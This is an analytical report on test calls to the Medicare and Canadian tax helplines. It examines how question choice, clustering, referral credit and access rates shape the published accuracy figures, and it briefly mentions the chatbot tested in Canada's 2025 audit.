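Agents on 1-800-MEDICARE had prepared answers to draw on. A law enacted in December 2003 created a drug discount card for Medicare patients, to last until a full drug benefit began in 2006, and instructed GAO to test the helpline. Over the next six months the line handled more than 9 million calls, over three times as many as in the previous six, and CMS more than doubled the number of agents.

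For the test in GAO's *Medicare* (December 2004), staff drafted 20 questions from the 100 topics that agents dealt with most often. They showed the questions and answers to CMS, which did not know which six GAO would use but raised no objection to those six. Callers posed as relatives of a Medicare patient and asked each of the six questions 70 times between 8 and 30 July, at hours that matched the pattern of real calls. Unlike the answer keys for the tax tests, these contained no probes, and four of the six had a single response point.

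Medigap is private insurance that covers some of the costs Medicare leaves to the patient. Part B is the optional part of Medicare that covers doctors' services for a monthly premium. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages GAO published for each question.

| Question | Accurate | Inaccurate | No answer | Accurate, all calls | Accurate, answered calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
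| Which discount card is cheapest for these drugs? | 53 | 10 | 7 | 76% | 84% |
| Does my mother qualify for the $600 drug credit? | 14 | 55 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Can my grandmother have a card as well as Medigap? | 57 | 11 | 2 | 81% | 84% |
| Will Medicare pay for a power wheelchair? | 45 | 10 | 15 | 64% | 82% |
| Should my husband join Part B while my job insures him? | 41 | 29 | 0 | 59% | 59% |
| Will Medicare pay for an eye exam and glasses? | 46 | 7 | 17 | 66% | 87% |
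| All 420 calls | 256 | 122 | 42 | 61% | 68% |

### Reading from a script

The line had more than 670 scripts. An agent typed key words from the caller's question, chose from a list of suggested scripts, and read out all or part of one. New agents needed a high-school diploma but no knowledge of Medicare, and received about two weeks of classroom training.

The question about the $600 credit, which helped people on low incomes to buy drugs, showed the weakness of this system. Each month the caller's mother received $765 from Social Security, $250 in rent from a tenant and $70 from a life insurance policy. The total of $1,085 was above the $1,048 limit for a single person, but life insurance paid in instalments did not count. Her countable income was $1,015, so she qualified. The general script gave the limit and referred agents to another script, which listed the kinds of income to leave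 out. In 55 of the 70 calls the agent looked only at the total and gave the wrong answer.

The caller had volunteered every relevant fact, so the problem was not that agents asked too few questions. They had to suspect that some kinds of income might be exempt, then follow a cross-reference while the caller waited. Their training did not prepare them well for this. On the written exam, 14 questions asked trainees to choose a script, and any of several acceptable scripts earned the mark, even if another fitted the question better.

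Other agents misunderstood their scripts. One script on power wheelchairs mentioned "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, and an agent explained that the patient needed enough room in the trunk of his car. Another told a caller that Medicare would cover an eye exam except for "refraction", the routine eye exam the caller had asked about, and admitted that she did not know what refraction was. In 20 calls about Part B, agents said that joining was a personal decision and that they could not answer, although a script on the subject existed. CMS and its main contractor did not routinely test scripts on agents or callers before using them. CMS replied that much of the wording came from publications it had tested on consumers. GAO answered that a text people understand on paper may still confuse them when an agent reads it aloud.

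A good script did help. Of the six questions, agents scored highest on the one about Medigap, which a single script answered clearly. They scored 81 percent on it.

CMS also objected, as the IRS had in 1989, that an incomplete answer is not an inaccurate one. Counting partial answers as correct could have changed the result of this test only slightly, because just two questions allowed them. On the wheelchair question, an agent had to mention both the doctor's prescription and the patient's share of the cost, which was at least $1,000. On the Part B question, an agent had to say both that the husband could wait and that he could sign up later in a special enrolment period. Agents gave 39 inaccurate answers to these questions, and 20 of those were the refusals to advise on Part B. If the other 19 had all been partial answers and counted as correct, the overall accuracy rate would have risen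 from 61 to 65 percent.

### Calls that ended without an answer

Forty-two calls produced no answer. In 21 of them, an agent or the automated system transferred the caller to a claims contractor that had closed for the day, because the contractors kept business hours while the helpline ran around the clock. The line cut off another 16 calls, one after 30 minutes on hold. Four failed because a web tool was down for maintenance, and one went to a wrong number.

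GAO divided its 256 accurate answers by all 420 calls, which gives 61 percent. Dividing by the 378 calls that got an answer gives 68 percent. This choice also changes how the questions rank, with the eye-exam question third on all calls, at 66 percent, but first on answered calls, at 87 percent. Among answered calls, four of the six questions lie between 82 and 87 percent, while the questions on Part B and the $600 credit are at 59 and 20 percent. Someone deciding whether to retrain agents needs the rate for answered calls, because it shows more clearly where agents lacked knowledge. The rate for all calls is the one needed to judge whether the public is well served, since it includes callers who got no answer.

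Of the 21 transferred calls, 14 ended with a recorded message that gave a number to ring in business hours. GAO's callers rang those numbers and got 10 accurate answers. Since some real callers would also have tried again, these answers could be counted, which would raise the rate from 61 to 63 percent of all calls. Treating the 20 refusals on Part B as non-answers instead of inaccurate answers would raise the original rate for answered calls from 68 to 72 percent. The same test could therefore be reported as showing anywhere from 61 to 72 percent accuracy, depending on how calls are counted.

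### What six questions can show

The usual formula gives the margin of error for 61 percent of 420 independent calls:

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 420) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

That margin is roughly how far the rate might have moved if GAO had asked the same six questions again. It does not account for the choice of questions. Without the question on the $600 credit, for example, agents would have scored 242 out of 350, or 69 percent, a shift of eight points, nearly twice the margin.

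The calls are not independent because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that every agent got a given question right or every agent got it wrong. Seventy calls on that question would then reveal no more than one call, and the test would amount to six observations. If instead all questions were equally hard, repeating them would lose nothing. Statisticians measure where a test lies between these extremes with rho, the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. The loss of information is the design effect:

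design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of calls per question. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the number of independent calls that would be equally informative. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

The published rates are enough for an estimate of rho. The variance of the six rates is about 0.047. Chance alone would produce about 0.003 of that with 70 calls per question, which leaves 0.044 for real differences between questions. The average variance within a question is about 0.202. So:

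rho = 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.202) = 0.18

design effect = 1 + 69 × 0.18 = 13.4

equivalent independent calls = 420 / 13.4 = 31

margin = 4.7 × √13.4 = 17 points

Even this is too narrow, because the estimate of the spread comes from only six numbers, and the proper multiplier for so few is 2.57 instead of 1.96. That multiplier raises the margin to more than 22 points, so the range runs from below 40 percent to above 80. For Medicare questions in general, the 61 percent is little more than a rough indication.

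In other tests of the same line, accuracy also depended heavily on the question. From January 2002 to May 2004, a CMS contractor placed about 300 test calls a month. GAO reports that in the first 19 months agents gave full answers to more than nine in ten calls on some questions and fewer than four in ten on others, and that these rates changed over time. Scripts probably make this worse, because a gap in one script can lead hundreds of agents to make the same mistake.

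An auditor can reduce the effect of clustering by asking more questions fewer times each. With the same rho, 420 calls spread over 60 questions would have a design effect of about 2.1 and a margin of error of just under 7 points. The joint tax test of 1989 used 14,876 calls on 62 questions, or about 240 for each. If its questions had varied as much as Medicare's, its margin of error for all tax questions would have been about 5 points, less than two points better than the 420-call design with 35 times as many calls.

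The design effect cannot correct a biased choice of questions. On the billing lines, each of the four questions got between one and five good answers out of 75, so rho is close to zero and the formula shows almost no clustering. But GAO had taken all four from the small, difficult class of calls about policy. GAO warned that the results of its 420 calls did not extend to the calls that real people made. It had chosen that number to detect differences between questions, and 70 calls per question were plenty to show that agents handled Medigap far better than the $600 credit.

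### The drug benefit in 2006

The full drug benefit, known as Part D, began on 1 January 2006. Patients had to choose among competing private plans by 15 May or risk a penalty. For GAO's *Medicare* (2006), callers again posed as relatives and asked each of five questions 100 times between 17 January and 7 February. Agents gave accurate and complete answers in 334 of the 500 calls, or 67 percent.

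| Question | What a correct answer contained | Accurate and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan covers these drugs at the lowest yearly cost? | The plan with the lowest estimated cost | 41% |
| Can a nursing-home resident who is not on Medicaid join? | The resident can choose whether to join | 79% |
| Can someone join and keep a Medigap policy? | It depends on whether the policy's drug coverage is as good as Medicare's; the insurer should have sent details | 66% |
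| What can a retiree do whose employer's drug coverage is worse than Medicare's? | Keep it and face a penalty for joining later, or drop it and join now | 58% |
| How can someone find out whether they qualify for extra help? | Ask the Social Security Administration | 90% |

Another 18 percent of calls got inaccurate answers, 3 percent got incomplete ones and 5 percent got none. GAO classed a further 8 percent as "inappropriate", meaning that the agent asked for personal details that the question did not require. Agents scored best on a question whose correct answer was a referral. In 2004, by contrast, GAO counted it as inaccurate when an agent referred a caller to AARP, an association for older people, instead of naming the cheapest discount card.

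The scripts again had mixed results. Agents scored 90 percent on extra help, which had its own script. They scored 58 percent on retiree coverage, which also had a script, but many agents did not follow it. They scored 79 percent on nursing homes, which had no specific script.

The rise from 61 to 67 percent is weak evidence of progress. The six-point gap would fall just short of statistical significance even if all the calls had been independent, and clustering weakens the evidence much further. CMS had made changes, however. The contractor that ran most of the centres told *Government Executive* (*Medicare help line needs improvement, GAO finds*, 2004) that it had already acted on every recommendation. The web page for GAO's *Medicare* (2004), the report on the public line, lists all four recommendations as implemented, including a change to stop transfers to closed offices. The 2006 questions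 could hardly test that change, since the transfers in 2004 had involved questions about wheelchairs and eye exams. The line accidentally cut off just under 4 percent of calls in both tests.

### Callers without a Medicare number

President George W. Bush's administration rejected the 2006 results the day after they came out. The White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2006) called the test "fundamentally flawed" because the callers were not real Medicare patients. Agents asked for a beneficiary number, as they normally would. Most real callers can supply one, but the test callers had none. The White House concluded that there was no evidence that agents gave wrong information in these cases.

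The objection is strongest for the question about the cheapest plan. In 35 of those 100 calls, the agent declined to answer without personal details such as a Medicare number or date of birth. CMS told GAO in its reply that the number brings up facts that may affect the choice, such as a low-income subsidy or drug coverage from a former employer, so it had stressed in training that agents should ask for it. For callers who have their card at hand, 41 percent is probably too low an estimate of accuracy. Excluding the 35 refusals, agents answered 41 of 65 calls correctly, or 63 percent.

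Agents did not need a Medicare number to answer the question. Their web tool could search by drugs and pharmacy alone, and 41 agents found the right plan that way. CMS's instructions allowed a general search for anyone calling on another person's behalf, as GAO's callers said they were. In 2004, 53 of 70 agents correctly answered a very similar question about discount cards from callers without a number. Many real callers are also sons and daughters who don't have a parent's card. A refusal misleads them if they take it to mean that no answer is available. The separate "inappropriate" category was a reasonable way to record these refusals, since the agents had not named the wrong plan.

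A number would have made little difference on the other four questions. The nursing home rule applied to everyone in the position the caller described. The caller asking about a retiree had already said that the existing coverage was worse than Medicare's. On Medigap, the agent only had to explain that the answer depended on the policy and that the insurer should have written to the patient. A patient's file might have helped with the question on extra help by showing whether the person already received it, but agents answered that question correctly 90 percent of the time without a file.

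Even if the objection is accepted in full and every "inappropriate" reply is counted as correct, the overall accuracy rate rises only from 67 to 75 percent. The White House had a stronger case in doubting that all the failed calls involved wrong information. GAO marked many answers on Medigap and retiree coverage as inaccurate because the agent had left out something important, so its 18 percent figure for inaccurate answers includes both omissions and false statements.

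The White House preferred a figure of 93 percent, which came from CMS's own monitoring of a random sample of real calls. Real callers have Medicare numbers, so the monitoring avoided the problem of test callers who have none. But the scoring was weak, at least in 2004, because reviewers could pass an answer that was true but incomplete, and their checklist did not specify what an accurate answer had to contain. In April 2004 CMS's reviewers scored about 94 percent of calls on all topics as accurate. That month, consultants working for CMS placed 49 test calls about the new drug card and drug benefit, scored them against written criteria, and found accuracy of between 39 and 69 percent.

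## Canada's tax helpline in 2017 and the gap between internal and outside tests

The Canada Revenue Agency's own monitoring, like Medicare's, showed much higher accuracy than test calls did. In 2016 the agency's reviewers found 6 percent of agents' answers inaccurate. In 2017 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made test calls and found 29 percent inaccurate.

Between February and April 2017, the auditors rang the agency's lines for individuals, businesses and benefits, in English and French, aiming to reach an agent 255 times. They asked 17 general questions, some taken from earlier tests by the agency and outside groups. For each call, they tried up to three times within 30 minutes, waiting at least four minutes between attempts. They left calls that never reached an agent out of the accuracy rate and did not publish how many there were, so the 29 percent covers only callers who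 got through.

The error rate was 36 percent on the individual line, 31 percent on the business line and 21 percent on the Canada child benefit line. The auditors published four of the questions that agents answered worst.

| Question | Correct answer | Some of the wrong answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does interest start on my 2015 tax assessment? | 2 May 2016 | 1 May 2015; 30 April, 3 May or 31 May 2016 | 84% |
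| How long must I keep the purchase papers for a rental property? | Indefinitely | Six years; it depends | 66% |
| When must I report a change in marital status for the child benefit? | By the end of the month after the change; a separation counts after 90 days apart | Immediately; after 90 days | 61% |
| When will you start collecting the tax if I object to a reassessment? | 90 days after the agency mails its decision on the objection | A couple of weeks; collection continues as normal | 52% |

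Some of these mistakes could cost the caller much more than others. The usual deadline of 30 April fell on a Saturday in 2016, which is probably why the correct answer was 2 May. A caller who was told 30 April and paid by then would lose nothing, but one who was told 31 May could have owed a month's interest. Both answers scored the same, and the auditors did not publish how many agents gave each date.

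The mistake about rental papers is more serious, because an owner who throws them away after six years may be unable to prove what the property cost, and so may have trouble working out the taxable gain on a sale. The agency can waive interest and penalties for someone who acted on wrong advice. But its telephone system could not record calls in 2017, so a caller had no easy way to prove what the agent had said.

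If the auditors spread their calls evenly, each question got 15, and these four produced about 39 of the roughly 74 wrong answers. The error rate on the other 13 questions would then be about 18 percent. (The split cannot have been exactly even, since no whole number of calls out of 15 gives 84 percent.) With 17 questions, the result depends a good deal on which ones were chosen. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 5.6 points on the 29 percent. If the questions varied in difficulty as much as Medicare's did in 2004, clustering by question widens the margin to about 10 points, for a range of roughly 19 to 39 percent.

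Politicians soon treated the failure rate on the worst question as the rate for the whole service. At a hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2017), opposition member Gérard Deltell told the agency's commissioner, Bob Hamilton, that his service had failed 84 percent of the time. Hamilton correctly replied that the figure came from a single question.

### Credit for a referral

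The auditors gave agents full credit for referring a caller to a senior colleague, which rewarded them for admitting they did not know the answer. The agency had told agents to transfer calls they could not answer, and Hamilton told the committee that guessing was wrong. Marking these referrals as errors would have penalised agents for following instructions.

Only referrals to a senior agent received credit. The auditors' list of wrong answers to the question about rental papers includes one from an agent who told the caller that it depends and sent them to the website.

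Under this rule, an agent who referred every caller would score 100 percent. Martin Dompierre, a senior official on the audit, told the committee that his staff said "Thank you" and counted the referral as a right answer. They did not find out whether the senior agent was available or knew the answer.

The audit report gives no count of referrals, but Dompierre told the committee there were 21, so the 255 calls break down approximately into 160 correct answers (63 percent), 21 referrals (8 percent) and 74 wrong answers (29 percent). The accuracy rate is 71 percent if referrals count as correct, 68 percent if they are excluded, and 63 percent if they count as wrong. Excluding them raises the error rate from 29 percent to about 32 percent. Dompierre said it would rise to 36 percent, so he had probably counted the referrals as wrong, which gives about 37 percent.

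The auditors did not publish the number of referrals for each question. The 16 percent of agents who passed the question about interest include any who referred the caller, so the share who knew the date may have been smaller.

The credit changed the result by at most eight points overall because agents seldom used it. That seems to have been normal, since the agency found in a 2016–17 study that agents passed on almost 8 percent of real calls, nearly always because they had not been trained to answer them.

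A referral can take up much of a caller's time. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business, an association of small firms, has tested the agency's business line since 2010. Barton and Auger (2020) describe its fourth test, in which staff made 200 calls in June 2019, in *CRA Call Centre Report Card*. Callers whom the first agent referred reached a senior agent an average of 59 minutes after the start of the call. The longest wait was two hours, and many callers hung up because they had other work to do. The agency had replaced its telephone system since 2017, so these waits do not show how long a referral would have taken for the auditors' callers, but they do show how much a test can miss if it ends at the referral.

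### Why the agency's reviewers found few mistakes

The agency's low error rates came from its National Quality and Accuracy Learning Program, whose reviewers checked at least six calls per agent every quarter. They found 7 percent of answers inaccurate in 2014 and 2015, and 6 percent in 2016. The auditors judged these results unreliable because most agents knew when someone was checking them.

The programme used three methods. In the first, a "certified listener" sat beside the agent. In the second, agents phoned other agents with general questions, but those tested often recognised their colleagues' voices, and in many cases the telephone display showed that the call came from a testing line. The third, remote listening, could have tested agents without their noticing, but only three of the nine call centres had the equipment. Agents also had to volunteer for it and could withdraw at any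 time. On average, it covered 11 percent of them.

Michael Ferguson, the Auditor General, told the committee that agents who know they are being tested are more likely to look an answer up than to give it "off the cuff". He thought his own auditors had noticed a difference between agents who took their time and those who answered quickly. Looking things up took effort, because agents on the individual line had about 29 computer applications to search. The monitored calls may therefore show fairly well what agents could do when they made that effort, rather than what ordinary callers got.

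The programme had also begun as a way to coach agents. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Taxpayer Services* (2010), an internal audit, found that managers did not use the programme to measure the accuracy of the helpline as a whole. At that time, listeners interpreted the items on their checklist differently from one another. They sat beside the agent and heard only the agent's half of the call, which made it hard to judge whether the answer fitted the question. By 2017 they could hear both sides.

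Detection is only part of the explanation, because the two tests covered different calls. The agency's listeners heard real calls, about 80 percent of which are account-specific. In the Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), officials used this point to reconcile a 92 percent accuracy rate from monitoring with the auditors' 17 percent on general questions about individual tax that year. If the share was the same in 2016, and agents gave wrong answers to 29 percent of general questions, the error rate x on account-specific calls that would produce 6 percent overall is:

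0.2 × 29 + 0.8 × x = 6, so x = 0.25 percent

The question mix could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it, because agents would have had to make errors on only one in 400 account calls, which is hard to believe. If real general questions were also easier than the auditors' and agents got 15 percent of them wrong, an error rate of about 4 percent on account calls would be enough to explain the gap.

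The auditors wrote that their test "confirmed" that agents' error rate was significantly higher than the agency's figure. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they asked only general questions. An independent review of recorded calls would have distinguished between the two explanations, but there were no recordings in 2017.

### Test calls by the agency and by business

When the agency made its own test calls, its results came much closer to the auditors'. Advisor.ca's *One in four CRA callers get wrong advice* (2015), citing the broadcaster CBC, reports that 11 employees phoned the call centres with routine questions and got accurate answers 75 percent of the time. This is almost certainly the business-line study that the auditors listed with an error rate of 17 percent. According to a footnote in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's report, the agency had left out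 one of its nine questions as an outlier, and including it would have raised the error rate from 17 to 25 percent.

If each question got the same number of calls, agents must have answered the omitted question wrongly about 89 percent of the time (9 × 25 − 8 × 17 = 89). In 1988 the IRS also dropped questions on which its agents did badly, but GAO reviewed those questions and agreed that they were flawed. A very high error rate is not by itself evidence that a question is flawed, and it may be the test's most useful finding.

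A later study by the agency's audit branch, in 2016, found an error rate of 20 percent on the individual and business lines, which is within the range of 19 to 39 percent around the outside auditors' result. The sharpest disagreement was therefore inside the agency, between the people who listened to agents and the audit branch.

The auditors also cited the business federation's tests, which found error rates of 24 percent (published in 2013) and 31 percent (published in 2017). *CRA Call Centre Report Card* (Van Tassel, 2017) describes the second test, in which 17 federation employees made 224 calls in June and July 2016. They asked four questions, on sales tax for customers in another province, employment insurance for a relative, a new programme of visits by tax officials, and how long to keep records. The federation had asked three of these questions in 2012.

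| Year of calls | Calls made | Calls scored | Correct and complete | Partial answer | Wrong | Correct and complete, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 145 | 116 | 76% | 13% | 11% | 61% |
| 2016 | 224 | 157 | 69% | 23% | 8% | 48% |
| 2019 | 200 | 101 | 60% | 28% | 13% | 30% |

The auditors' table listed the federation's 24 and 31 percent as inaccurate responses, but most of the 31 percent were partial answers. Between 2012 and 2016 the share of wrong answers fell from 11 to 8 percent, while the share of partial answers rose by ten points. The 8 percent is the better measure of how often agents misinformed business owners, and it is close to the agency's own 6 percent. The agency's checklist also had a category for partly correct answers, at least in 2010. If the agency's reviewers left those out of the error rate, that would explain some of the remaining gap, but the auditors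 did not publish how the reviewers treated them.

The apparent decline is also weak evidence. The 2016 test had only four questions, with about 39 scored calls on each, so its margin of error is around 20 points if the questions varied as much as Medicare's. The federation changed one question between 2012 and 2016 and two more before 2019, when it deliberately chose topics whose rules had recently changed.

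### The chance of getting a right answer

Many people who called the agency in 2016–17 never got as far as an answer that anyone could score. The agency received 53.5 million calls between March 2016 and March 2017 and blocked 54 percent of them with a busy signal or a message to try later. Another 14 percent went to an automated system, and 32 percent reached an agent. Multiplying that share by the auditors' accuracy rate gives the chance that a single call produced a right answer:

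0.32 × 0.71 = 0.23, or 23 percent

The agency's own figures give a very different result. It reported that about 90 percent of callers got through, and its reviewers found 94 percent of answers accurate, which together imply that about 85 percent of callers got an accurate answer. The access figure included people who reached only the automated system and counted someone who got through on the fourth attempt as fully served. The agency blocked calls to protect its published target of answering most callers within two minutes.

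The 23 percent figure assumes that the auditors' 17 questions are typical of what callers ask, although most callers have account-specific questions. It includes the credit for referrals, without which it falls to 20 percent. It also assumes that the chance of getting through is unrelated to the quality of the answer. At busy times agents may be more rushed or less experienced, and then more calls would fail for both reasons at once.

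The most important assumption is that each call stands alone. The 53.5 million calls came from 6.8 million telephone numbers, and callers made three or four attempts a week on average. If every attempt had an independent 32 percent chance of reaching an agent, the chance of getting through at least once in three attempts would be:

1 − 0.68³ = 0.69, or 69 percent

Multiplying that by 71 percent accuracy gives a 49 percent chance of a right answer. Attempts a few minutes apart are not independent, because a line that is busy now will probably be busy soon. The estimate still fits the federation's 2016 results, when its callers also allowed themselves three attempts in 30 minutes and 48 percent of their calls ended in a correct and complete answer. The 23 percent therefore describes calls. The share of people who eventually got a right answer was much higher, though it took redialling.

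*Only 61 per cent of callers received full and accurate information* (Canadian Federation of Independent Business, 2013) had already reported a combined figure, the share of all 145 calls that received accurate answers. By 2017 the federation was counting only calls that got through, and it recalculated the earlier result on that basis as 76 percent. Leaving out the other calls hides much of the decline. Between 2012 and 2019, accuracy among calls that got through fell by 16 percentage points, while the share of all calls that received a complete answer halved.

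The last row of that table also shows how the access problem changed. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 2, Call Centres—Canada Revenue Agency* (2018) records that the agency promised a new telephone system, a national queue and call recording. When the federation tested the new system in 2019, its callers got no busy signals but waited an average of 15 minutes for the first agent. Two of the four questions generally needed a senior agent, which meant a second wait, and only 101 of the 200 calls produced any answer.

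### Veterans' benefits in the United States

American auditors had combined access and accuracy in the same way seven years before the Canadian audit. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of National Call Centers and the Inquiry Routing and Information System* (2010) examined the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) helpline for people claiming benefits. Callers made 7.41 million attempts in the 2009 fiscal year, and 76 percent reached an agent. The department's reviewers judged that agents answered 72 percent of callers' issues correctly.

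A call covered 1.46 issues on average, and a caller with two questions needs two right answers, so the inspector general did not simply multiply the two rates. In a random sample of 65 calls that reviewers had monitored, agents had answered every issue correctly in 42, or 64.6 percent. Multiplying that by the 76 percent chance of reaching an agent gives a 49 percent chance that a call reached an agent and got only correct answers. Because the sample was small, the 90 percent range was wide, from 42 to 56 percent.

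The department called the result misleading because it counted attempts rather than people, and most callers who hear a busy signal ring back. The inspector general kept the figure, saying it gave the "bottom line" for a user, but reworded it as the chance that any one call would succeed. The department was right that 49 percent could not be the share of veterans who got help. A rate per call is still useful because, unlike a rate per person, it falls when people have to redial.

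The American accuracy rate of 72 percent and the Canadian rate of 71 percent come from different kinds of test. The department's reviewers listened silently to real calls that they chose by judgment instead of at random. They passed an answer as "substantially correct" if it dealt with the main reason for the call, even if the agent left out relevant information or made a mistake on a side point. Only 43 percent of answers were completely correct.

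The department's earlier test calls had scored far lower. According to the Sun Journal, the department's testers in 2004 graded 19 percent of answers as completely correct and 16 percent as mostly correct. One tester asked how his father, who had served in Vietnam, could find out whether he had been exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange. The agent said that only the father would know, and hung up laughing. Agents may have improved by 2009, and the questions were different. If agents had still scored 35 percent, the combined rate would have been 27 percent instead of 49. That is close to Canada's 23 percent, even though a call was more than twice as likely to reach an agent as in Canada.

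## Canada's 2025 audit, which tested staff and chatbots together

The Canadian tax agency began recording its calls in 2018. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada audited the helpline again in 2025. Its staff made test calls, as before, and also reviewed recordings, rechecked some of the agency's own quality reviews, and asked the agency's chatbot and other AI tools six questions. Their accuracy rates for this one helpline range from 17 to 98 percent.

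### The test calls

The auditors made 167 test calls between February and May 2025 and asked only general questions. Of these, 150 went to the ordinary lines and 17 to a line for the northern territories, whose callers get priority in the queue. The auditors scored accuracy and completeness separately. The times in the table cover the 150 ordinary calls.

| Area | Accurate | Complete | Wait for an agent | Time with the agent | Of which on hold |
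|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 36 min | 16 min | 3 min |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 39 min | 19 min | 6 min |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 23 min | 17 min | 5 min |

The auditors did not publish definitions of accuracy or completeness. In all their results, completeness never exceeds accuracy, so an answer probably had to be accurate to count as complete. If so, about two in five of the accurate answers on benefits and business taxes left out something the caller needed. For benefits, readers can use the 56 percent accuracy rate if they accept partial answers, or the 33 percent completeness rate if they do not. On individual taxes the two rates are equal, so partial answers cannot explain the agents' poor results there.

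Agents also kept callers on hold for less time on individual taxes than in the other two areas. Perhaps they looked up fewer answers, though three averages are weak evidence for this. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, blamed poor tools and how little weight the agency gave accuracy when evaluating staff. Her auditors found no difference between English and French calls.

The auditors published none of the questions or answer keys. They also did not state how many calls each area received or how they scored referrals, which had earned credit in 2017. According to the Western Standard, the office refused to publish the questions and turned down a request under the Access to Information Act without explanation. The office had printed four examples in 2017. Without at least a few, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2025 questions were hard, obscure or flawed, as some of the IRS's were in 1988.

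Judging by the waiting times, a fair guess is that each area received about 50 of the 150 ordinary calls. The average length of all 150 calls was 50.0 minutes, which equals the plain average of the three areas' figures (52, 58 and 40). The two would match if each area received 50 calls, but also if the auditors simply averaged the three figures.

If the 50 calls about individual tax were independent, the margin of error on their 17 percent accuracy rate would be about 10 points. The number of different questions the auditors asked matters more. They wrote that they asked "a maximum of 5 questions" during the calls, which could mean five per call or five altogether. If the questions varied in difficulty as much as Medicare's did in 2004, clustering would widen the margin to about 17 points if each area had its own five questions, and to about 24 points if five questions covered all three areas,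 with only one or two for each. In the second case, the true rate for individual tax questions could be anywhere from near zero to about 40 percent, which would still be poor.

### One bad rate for three services

As in 2017, the opposition member Gérard Deltell took the worst figure for the whole, telling the committee that callers got wrong information four times out of five. That was true of individual tax questions only. If the three areas received equal numbers of calls, agents answered accurately in about 42 percent of the test calls:

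(17 + 56 + 54) / 3 = 42

Real callers do not divide themselves equally. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, 69 percent of the calls that agents answered were on the individual tax lines, 10 percent on the benefits lines and 21 percent on the business lines. Reweighting the test results to match gives a lower rate:

0.69 × 17 + 0.10 × 56 + 0.21 × 54 = 29

The auditors measured 42 percent in their test. The 29 percent is an estimate of what they would have found if their questions had been spread across the lines in proportion to each line's traffic. It assumes that general questions make up the same share of calls on every line.

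Agents on the individual tax lines answered 7.2 million of 23.1 million calls, or 31 percent. Multiplying that by the 17 percent accuracy rate gives a 5 percent chance that a single call with a general question produced an accurate answer. People who redialled had a better chance, as they did in 2017.

The rates cannot show how much the service declined after 2017, when agents accurately answered 64 percent of questions on the individual line, because the auditors asked different questions and may have scored referrals differently. When Deltell described a dramatic decline to Hogan, she did not endorse his account. She replied that some things had improved but that answers to basic tax questions were still not accurate, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*.

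### What the recordings showed

The auditors also drew a representative sample of 153 recorded calls, 51 in each area, and scored general and account-specific calls separately. They published only percentages, but with 51 calls per area, very few combinations of whole-number counts fit. The counts in the table are inferred from the percentages, assuming each call was counted once. For business taxes, 20 general calls and 31 account-specific calls would also fit.

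| Area | General: accurate | General: complete | Account-specific: accurate | Account-specific: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 50% (4 of 8) | 38% (3 of 8) | 93% (40 of 43) | 86% (37 of 43) |
| Benefits | 89% (8 of 9) | 89% (8 of 9) | 98% (41 of 42) | 90% (38 of 42) |
| Business taxes | 80% (8 of 10) | 80% (8 of 10) | 71% (29 of 41) | 61% (25 of 41) |

The 50 percent accuracy for general questions on individual taxes comes from only eight calls, four of them answered correctly. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 84 percent, so it barely includes the 17 percent from the test calls. Agents may have done better with real callers than with the auditors, but eight calls are too few to show this.

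The rate for account-specific questions on individual taxes is much more certain. At 40 out of 43, it has a range of 81 to 99 percent. Agents do well on such calls because they can read the file to answer a question such as whether the agency has processed a child benefit application. About 45 percent of the account-specific questions concerned the agency's online portal, MyAccount, and many of these callers needed help logging in rather than tax advice.

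Business taxes do not fit this pattern. Agents on the business lines did slightly worse on account-specific calls than on general ones, and gave complete answers to only 61 percent of the account-specific calls. There were so few general calls that this difference could easily be due to chance, but the business lines were clearly weaker than the other lines on account-specific calls.

### Why 17, 50 and 84 percent can all be true

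An accuracy rate for all of a helpline's calls is an average, weighted by the question mix. If g is the share of general questions:

overall rate = g × (rate on general questions) + (1 − g) × (rate on account-specific questions)

With general questions at about 20 percent of calls, the recordings for individual taxes imply:

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 93 = 84

The 20 percent is the share of general questions across all lines. In the sample of individual tax calls, the share seems to have been 8 of 51, or 16 percent, and counting the accurate calls directly (44 of 51) gives an overall rate of 86 percent. The choice of figure makes little difference, because at least four-fifths of calls are of the kind that agents handle well. Even if agents had answered only 17 percent of general questions accurately, as in the test calls, the overall rate would have been 78 percent.

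The three rates describe different sets of calls. The 17 percent rate covers questions about tax rules that the auditors wrote. The 50 percent rate covers general questions from real people. The auditors' examples include requests for the contact details of another part of the agency, which are easier to answer than questions about who qualifies for a credit. The 84 percent rate covers all calls, including those from people who could not log in.

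The 50 percent may also be too high because a recording leaves out facts the agent never asked about, though eight calls are too few to estimate by how much.

The right rate depends on the purpose. The 84 percent rate measures how well the helpline serves its callers overall. Someone about to call with a question on tax rules should expect something nearer 17 or 50 percent. A chatbot that cannot open a taxpayer's file answers only general questions, so it must be compared with agents on general questions alone, because the 84 percent rate includes work that the chatbot never attempts.

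The same method, with general questions making up 20 percent of the questions on each line, gives an estimated accuracy of 84 percent for individual taxes, 96 percent for benefits and 73 percent for business taxes. Weighting these by the number of calls agents answered gives 83 percent overall, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

### The agency's own rate

The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates of over 87 percent since 2019, and 94 percent for 2024–25. The question mix, its best defence in 2017, could not explain the whole gap in 2025. If agents had answered every account-specific question perfectly, and general questions at the reweighted 29 percent of the test calls, the overall rate would have been:

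0.2 × 29 + 0.8 × 100 = 86

So this approach cannot produce a figure of 94 percent. Either the general questions that real callers ask are much easier than the auditors' questions, or the agency's reviewers are too lenient, and there is some evidence for both.

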